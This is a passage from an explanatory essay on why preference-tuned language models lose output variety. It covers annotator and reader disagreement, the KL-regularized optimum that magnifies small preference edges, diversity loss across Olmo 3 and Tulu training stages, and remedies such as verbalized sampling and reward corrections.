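In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers judged the same excerpts, which avoids this problem. When the AI had only a prompt to work from, the odds ratio for choosing its text on writing quality was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers, where 1 means no preference.

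Read as simple odds, the ratio of 1.82 would mean that general readers chose the AI text 65% of the time, but they chose it in only 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. The analysis apparently treats the two excerpts in a pair as separate observations, which squares the odds. If so, general readers chose the AI text about 57% of the time and trained readers about 27%, so the groups still clearly lean in opposite directions.

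*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar split. Experts preferred the human text to a prompted AI's in 82.7% of comparisons, and lay readers did in 44.0%. Lay readers often said they chose a text because it flowed well or was easier to follow. One, judging an imitation of the novelist David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were "so unbearably long".

The split between experts and lay readers mostly disappeared when the AI had further training on high-quality books. Experts then preferred the AI text 62.2% of the time and lay readers 68.9%. This suggests the experts disliked something about the prompted text that the further training removed, rather than machine writing in general. They may have disliked conventional phrasing, but the published comparisons don't test this because they compare human texts with AI texts, not typical texts with unusual ones.

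Lay readers may fail to recognize good writing. Long sentences are part of Wallace's style, so a reader who marks an imitation down for them has misjudged the task. The trained readers also agreed with each other far more, with a kappa of 0.41 on writing quality compared with 0.08 for general readers. If they judged independently, their agreement is some evidence that the writing they preferred was better.

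But experts may also value qualities that most readers don't want. Writing programmes teach a shared taste, which leads people to agree whether or not the writing they prefer is better. *The Reader is the Metric* finds a group of mostly lay readers whose ratings depend on a text's readability and the richness of its language. People who read for pleasure aren't making a mistake when they want a story they can follow.

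One test would be to tell lay readers what the experts saw in the human text and ask them to choose again. Those who still preferred the easier text would not be making a mistake, at least judged by their own benefit. Nobody seems to have run this test. Until someone does, a developer can reasonably match the judges to the audience, using lay readers for a bedtime story and editors for a literary magazine.

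### Disagreement between raters, and within one

General readers agreed so little that an average preference of 57% describes few of them well. Chatbot preference data has the same problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred opposite answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators for every pair. These counts leave out pairs where everyone's preference was slight. In 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

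The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, and many had more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable meanings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| How technical to be | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors matter in up to a quarter of these cases, either because someone overlooked a mistake or because annotators disagreed about how serious it was.

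Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what people want, not from mistakes, so a single typicality weight is hard to interpret. If half the raters had a weight of 0.80 and the other half had −0.10, a regression on all their choices would give roughly 0.35, about the same as if everyone had that weight. If the justified weight is 0.25, half the raters favor typical answers far too much and the other half too little, but the pooled estimate would look like a mild bias shared by everyone. The HelpSteer regression produced only a pooled estimate, so it doesn't rule this out.

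Reward models further hide disagreement among annotators. The ones Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed.

Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions they had themselves asked ChatGPT earlier. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the pairs. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

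With so few people and pairs, the true rate could easily be 57% or 79%. The observed 68% is what we would expect if a rater had an 80% chance of choosing her usual favourite each time, because she would then make the same choice twice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Even someone who knew her taste perfectly could then predict only 80% of her choices. This is another reason not to compare a typical answer's 59% win rate with 100%.

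When raters are this inconsistent, we also can't infer a settled taste for convention from one slight preference. A rater who marks the stock joke as slightly better today may well choose the fresh one a few days later. A small lean toward the familiar would still show up over thousands of such choices, though.

The same participants' choices show that judging answers on someone else's behalf is hard. A language model that saw their questions and some of their personal background predicted their clear preferences 59.6% of the time, and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%. The study chose pairs in which only one answer drew on that background, so these figures may not hold for ordinary questions. But a paid rater who knows nothing about the user has even less information, so choosing the conventional answer is a sensible guess at what the user wants.

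### How much of taste can people put into words?

Developers could try to correct raters' taste by giving them explicit criteria, such as a rule to reward originality. This works only to the extent that words can capture what makes an answer good. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of a text's quality words can capture, using 2.8 million texts from seven fields. They looked at which texts had earned upvotes, prizes, publication or acceptance, rather than hiring raters.

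They trained one model to predict these outcomes from scores on written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. Another model learned from the texts and outcomes directly, so it could also pick up qualities that nobody had described. The researchers then compared how far each model rose above guessing. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, the criteria ranked a more popular story above a less popular one 66.5% of the time, and the full model did so 79.2% of the time. The criteria therefore captured

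$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = 57\%$$

of the preference that the full model could predict.

Written criteria generally captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured 61% to 85%, and less on some individual tasks. Jokes were easier to explain than the researchers expected. On a Reddit joke forum, criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference, and one of the most useful criteria was whether a joke misdirects the reader before the punchline.

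The unexplained part could come from something other than taste. A model trained on upvotes may learn that stories on certain topics do well, or that posts from certain years got more votes. The researchers searched for such shortcuts and removed those they found, but the gap remained. They also estimated that any undiscovered criteria could add little. Still, they do not claim that the whole gap is unspoken taste.

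Two people then read texts that scored highly under the full model but not under the criteria, and described what they had in common. They noted clear writing in about a third of the texts, a twist or surprise in about a quarter, and novelty in about a sixth. Overused idioms were common in the texts used for contrast. So readers who choose what to upvote seem to reward some departures from the expected. But they aren't paid raters working through a queue, and they may have come to the forum looking for something new.

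Novelty is hard to write into a rule because it depends on what else exists. A rater can check whether a joke has a punchline by reading it, but she can recognise a stale joke only if she has heard it before. The full model was trained on thousands of texts from the same forum, which may be why it detected novelty.

Experts' choices were easier to put into words than crowds' choices. Criteria explained editors' lists of the best stories as well as the full model did, compared with 57% for the crowd's upvotes. Written criteria will therefore tend to move raters toward expert taste. That taste isn't necessarily better, since editors often have to defend their picks to colleagues and may choose stories that are easier to defend.

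Spangher and colleagues found a sign of that cost when they used both models to rank AI-written answers to the same prompts. The answer that the full model scored highest ranked at about the 70th percentile by the written criteria, while the answer that scored highest on the criteria ranked at only about the 60th percentile by the full model. No people judged these answers, so both models could be wrong. If the pattern holds for readers, a rule against conventional answers might correct a bias but also discard something that readers liked and couldn't name.

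### Verdicts by type of task

None of the studies of clinicians, evaluators or readers measured typicality directly, so the verdicts below are inferences from what these people chose and how easily they could check it.

| Type of task | Likely verdict on a preference for the conventional answer | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer that the rater can check, such as arithmetic | Mostly sound, because the conventional answer is usually correct and the rater can reject it when it isn't | Moderate: people usually put visible correctness first in the image experiment, but they had instructions to do so |
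| One right answer that the rater can't check, such as a diagnosis | Partly a sensible cue and partly a bias, in unknown proportions | Weak: clinicians' choices follow both safety and presentation |
| A conventional form that the user wants, such as a cover letter | Mostly sound | Weak: the argument is good, but there is little data |
| Many right answers that are easy to check, such as naming a US state | A bias if correctness is the standard | Strong as logic, but untested on raters here |
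| Creative writing for general readers | Often sound by the readers' own standard | Moderate that many prefer text that is easy to follow; weak for typicality itself |
| Creative writing judged by trained writers | Probably a bias by their standard | Moderate: they clearly prefer human writing to prompted AI, but not to AI with further training on good books |

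## Can each choice be sound and training on them still narrow the model?

Suppose the rater was right that the mugging joke is a little funnier than the one about cold brew. A chatbot trained on her choice may then tell the mugging joke to everyone who asks for a coffee joke. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model was asked for a coffee joke five times and gave the mugging joke every time. That is a poor result for someone who wanted several jokes to choose from, even if the mugging joke was the best one available.

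Raters can be right about each answer even if training on their choices makes the model's answers less varied. A preference pair shows only which answer a rater chose, but having both answers may be better than having two copies of the chosen one. Raters would have to compare sets of answers to express that, such as five copies of one joke against five different jokes.

The value of variety depends on the use. Suppose 55% of users like joke A better, 45% like joke B better, and the model can't tell which kind of user is asking. If it always tells joke A, 55% of users get their favourite. If it tells A 55% of the time and B the rest, only $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 50.5\%$ do. Always telling A is best when each user wants one joke. But if each user wants two, telling one of each gives everyone their favourite.

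Variety also matters when people use a model to learn what others think. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know what share of customers prefers each dish, but a model that always outputs the majority's choice would give the same answer whether the split was 51 to 49 or 90 to 10.

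### How a small edge becomes a large one

Developers want a tuned model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model. In the standard method, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often one already trained to imitate example answers. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so the reward dominates when $\beta$ is small.

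At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The gain from extra probability must therefore be the same for every answer:

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta = \text{constant}$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the formula for the ideal tuned model that appeared earlier:

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

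For any two answers, the log-odds change by the difference in reward divided by $\beta$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^{*}(A)}{\pi^{*}(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

Suppose raters prefer a conventional answer to a fresh one 55% of the time, and they are right to. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the conventional answer's reward is higher by $\log(55/45) = 0.20$. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies its odds against the fresh answer by $e^{0.20/0.1}$, or about 7.4. If the base model gave the two answers equally often, the tuned model gives the conventional one 88% of the time and the fresh one 12%.

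The table shows the same calculation for other splits and other values of $\beta$, always for two answers that start out equally likely.

| Share of raters who prefer answer A | Share of A when β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With $\beta = 1$, the model's answers match the raters' split. A smaller $\beta$ gives the majority's choice a larger share than it has among raters. With no pull toward the base model ($\beta = 0$), even a 51 to 49 split would leave only the majority's answer. Xiao and colleagues point out that this happens even with a perfect reward model. Developers often stop training before the model reaches the optimum, which reduces the effect.

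Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so $\beta = 0.1$ has this meaning only if the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale. The ratio can be much larger. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reward gap of 0.1 with $\beta = 0.001$, a value it describes as commonly used. That multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$.

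*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that the pull toward the base model prevents mode collapse because every answer the base model could give keeps some probability. Those probabilities do stay above zero, but an answer with one chance in $10^{43}$ will never appear in practice.

The effect is also strong when there are many good answers. Suppose a base model is equally likely to tell any of ten jokes, and one joke's reward is 0.20 higher than each of the others'. With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises that joke's share from 10% to 45%. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two independent answers match, which here rises from 10% to 24%, about the same as for a model with only four equally likely jokes.

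These calculations do not depend on why raters preferred the conventional answer. If raters had given it the same edge of 0.20 only because it was familiar, the tuned model would still end at 88 to 12. So if a model gives the same answer every time, that is not evidence that its raters were biased.

Narrowing can also be desirable. If 10% of raters misread a sum and choose the wrong total, a model that reproduced the raters' 90/10 split would be wrong 10% of the time. With a small $\beta$, training on the same choices makes the model give the correct total almost every time.

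Training doesn't always move a model toward convention, either. Suppose raters prefer the fresh joke 55 to 45, but the base model tells the stock joke five times as often. The two jokes become equally likely when $\beta = 0.20/\log 5$, which is about 0.125. With a weaker pull toward the base model, the fresh joke becomes more common, and at $\beta = 0.1$ its share rises from 17% to 60%. With a stronger pull, the stock joke remains more common even though raters like it less.

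### How much more does typicality narrow the output?

Zhang and colleagues put their reward, true usefulness plus $\alpha$ times log-probability, into this formula and get

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is the same, so the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}$. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature: it shifts probability toward answers the base model already favoured. This is why Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tiebreaker.

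The tie has to be close, though. They allow for approximately equal usefulness, but when $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of only 0.1 in true usefulness multiplies the tuned model's odds of giving the more useful answer over the other by 2.7. Unbiased raters would split 52.5 to 47.5 over such a pair, which would take a great many ratings to distinguish from a tie. So when a tuned model keeps giving one joke, it is hard to rule out a small real advantage as part of the reason.

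The size of $\gamma$ is also a problem. Putting the HelpSteer estimate of $\alpha = 0.57$ into the formula with $\beta = 0.1$ gives $\gamma = 6.7$, which would turn a 60 to 40 preference between two answers in the base model into 94 to 6 in the tuned model. But the estimate comes from average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

The rest of this calculation is independent of the paper and serves only to show the scale of the mismatch. If all answers have $n$ tokens, the average is the total divided by $n$, and the exponent becomes

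$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{n\beta}$$

| Length of each answer | Exponent with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 | What a base-model split of 60 to 40 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | 94 to 6 |
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 63 to 37 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 60 to 40 |

For one-word answers, the two versions agree. For a 200-token answer, the exponent is 1.03 instead of 6.7, so two answers that are almost equally likely under the base model remain so. The estimate of $\alpha$ came from ordinary chatbot answers, so it may not hold for one-word answers.

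An exponent of 1.03 can still matter, because whole answers often differ greatly in probability. If one 200-token answer's log-probability is 0.6 nats per token higher than another's, roughly the standard deviation among HelpSteer's tied pairs, the total difference is 120 nats. The typicality term then adds 0.34 to the more probable answer's reward and multiplies its odds over the other by about 31. With an exponent of 6.7, the term would multiply those odds by $e^{684}$.

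Typicality could therefore push a model noticeably toward plainer wording, and the direction of Zhang and colleagues' result holds for answers of equal length. But their estimate doesn't support the extreme sharpening that the formula appears to predict for long answers. The estimate better explains why a model keeps naming California when asked for a US state than why it keeps writing the same story.

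### Narrowing without biased raters

Models also lose variety when no rater is involved. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random. A program gave either number a reward of 1 and anything else a reward of 0. Across several values of $\beta$, all but one of the ordinary training runs produced a model that gave only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

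In the ideal solution, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the base model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Training therefore can't be expected to even out odds that started unequal, and these runs may have narrowed the model even further than the formula implies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model toward a few of several comparably good outcomes, and that the pull toward the base model merely opposes this pressure.

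Much of the loss can come even earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

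Two of the versions they studied went through the same three stages with different data. In the first stage, the Think version learned from reasoning written by two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a broader mix of sources. Next came direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning. A third group, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages. The table shows how much variety remained after each stage, calculated from the published losses.

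| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% of base model | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | stage skipped | stage skipped | 93% |

Measured against the base model, supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest loss of variety in both Think and Instruct. Preference optimization reduced Instruct's variety by 23 percentage points but Think's by only 4, probably because Think had little left to lose. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the copy of Think that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Instruct's variety rose from 38% to 62% as it learned from the broader data, then fell during preference optimization.

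Some of the preference pairs for Instruct came from a GPT model's judgements, so its 23-point loss doesn't measure human taste. The data for the first stage contained no comparisons. A taste for conventional text could still have influenced which examples the developers used, but that differs from raters choosing the familiar answer from a pair.

Karouzos and colleagues also found that, on tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When they looked at correct answers alone, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems, and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Most of the loss on the instruction test was therefore a narrowing among good answers.

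The results for stories come closest to showing sound choices and lost variety together. The base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories per prompt, while Think and Instruct each produced about 2.6, a loss of about 63%. But a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all of the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. If readers agree with the judge, a rater who always chose the Think or Instruct story over the base model's would nearly always be right, and her choices would favor the model with less variety.

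*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested supervised fine-tuning more directly. The researchers had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and compared the stories' settings, characters, genres and other features. The more example answers a model had trained on, the less varied its stories became. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than small ones, but among publicly released tuned models, the larger ones usually wrote less varied stories. The researchers suggest that larger models match the narrow range of the example answers more closely.

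Skobelev and colleagues found a compatible result when they tuned four models on large samples of real survey answers. The models' variety moved close to that of the people surveyed, though three of the four had been too repetitive before tuning. With computer programs, some models started out more varied than the human solutions, and tuning reduced their variety. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to pass on the variety of its examples, whether high or low.

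Zhang and colleagues' own experiment suggests that preference data caused less than half of the narrowing they observed. They measured variety in poems from Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1. The base model scored 45.4%, and the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference optimization. About 70% of the total fall came before the model was trained on any preference pairs, although preference optimization then halved the remaining variety.

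Base models also go off topic more often, so part of their variety isn't useful. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that raters' taste for typical text largely causes mode collapse. They fit better with that taste playing a smaller role, where preference data adds to narrowing that has already begun.

### What happens when users ask for variety

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no further training. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with a probability for each. This works because the most likely reply to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list, rather than the stock joke that a request for one would most likely get. The user can also ask for answers with a probability below some threshold, and lowering the threshold tends to produce more variety.

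When asked directly for a US state, a model answered California 95% of the time. Over 40 such questions, direct requests produced 10% of the possible correct answers on average, and verbalized sampling produced 67%, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 100% to 96%. Asking for a list without probabilities produced 64% of the possible answers, with the same share correct.

For creative writing, 30 people per task compared pairs of texts and rated how different they were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

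| Task | One request per answer | List without probabilities | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all of the improvement for jokes came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities made more of a difference.

The paper's introduction reports that verbalized sampling improved human evaluation scores by 25.7%. Those scores measured variety, not quality, and the figure roughly matches the increase for poems. The researchers measured quality with scores from a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By those scores, the basic method lowered quality somewhat, though less for larger models. Versions that had the model reason first or answer over several turns raised quality in the larger models.

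If people agreed with those scores, a model could give considerably more varied answers with little loss in the quality of each one. But that wouldn't show that the original preference for stock answers was a bias, because those answers could still be slightly better. If raters prefer one joke to another by 55 to 45, using the second instead would lower quality very little, and a modest quality test could easily miss the difference.

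The success of verbalized sampling doesn't identify the cause of the narrowing either. Asking for five different answers should help whether biased raters, a small $\beta$ or uniform example answers made the model repetitive. The method's success does show that tuned models can still produce much of the variety they seemed to have lost. After preference optimization, verbalized sampling restored Tulu's poems to about two thirds of the base model's variety.

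The remaining third may be harder to recover. Springer and colleagues also found that asking for several stories at once increased variety without closing the gap to the base model. They had more success when they labelled documents with their topics and other features during the base model's training, then kept later tuning from changing how the model chose those labels. For stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in a model with 2.5 billion parameters.

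### Correct the reward or seek variety?

A developer who believes that raters overvalue typical answers could subtract typicality from the reward. Whether this helps depends on how much weight typicality deserves, and dividing the reward by a small $\beta$ magnifies any error in the correction.

The table uses the HelpSteer estimate of raters' typicality weight, 0.35 per standard deviation, with $\beta = 0.1$. It compares leaving the reward unchanged with subtracting the full 0.35. The deserved weights are invented, and each factor shows how far the odds between two answers one standard deviation apart in typicality would be from their correct value.

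| Weight that typicality deserves | Error if the developer leaves the reward alone | Error if the developer subtracts all 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | odds 2.7 times too high for the typical answer | odds 12 times too high for the unusual answer |
| 0.05 | odds 20 times too high for the typical answer | odds 1.6 times too high for the unusual answer |

Fully correcting for typicality is a large improvement if typicality is mostly bias, but it does more harm than the bias it removes if typicality is mostly a valid cue. On health questions, for example, it could make a model answer with the rare tumour much more often than it should. It would be best to subtract only the unjustified part, but that requires knowing how much weight typicality deserves in the task. Developers who tried to remove the whole effect of length had the same difficulty.

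GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require an estimate of bias. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer and leaves the reward of anything below it unchanged. Every answer $y$ above it gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

where $z$ is the good answer that the base model finds most probable. A less probable answer gets a larger bonus, just enough to cancel the base model's preference against it. In the ideal solution, all answers above the threshold are then equally likely. Since the size of the bonus comes from $\beta$ and the base model's probabilities, the method makes no claim about whether raters were wrong.

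In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many of the corrected runs produced both numbers about equally often. The researchers also trained a small chat model and had it answer creative prompts several times each. A reward model not used in training scored the answers. The two versions of the method averaged 1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.28 and 1.32 for two standard methods. The average number of distinct answers rose from about 3.9 to 4.1 and 4.6, though the smaller gain is within the margin of error. Semantic variety hardly changed and stayed below the base model's.

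The threshold still requires a judgement of quality. If that judgement comes from a reward model that undervalues unusual answers, some good unusual answers will fall below the threshold and get no bonus. The method also ignores real differences among the answers above the threshold, so a joke that deserves to win 55 to 45 loses its advantage. A developer might accept that for jokes but not for medical advice.

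Users can ask for variety directly, which lets them decide how much they want without changing the reward. Someone planning a comedy set can ask for twenty jokes and discard the stale ones, while someone who wants to know what 17 times 24 is can ask for a single answer. Neither has to know whether the raters who trained the model preferred the mugging joke for a good reason.
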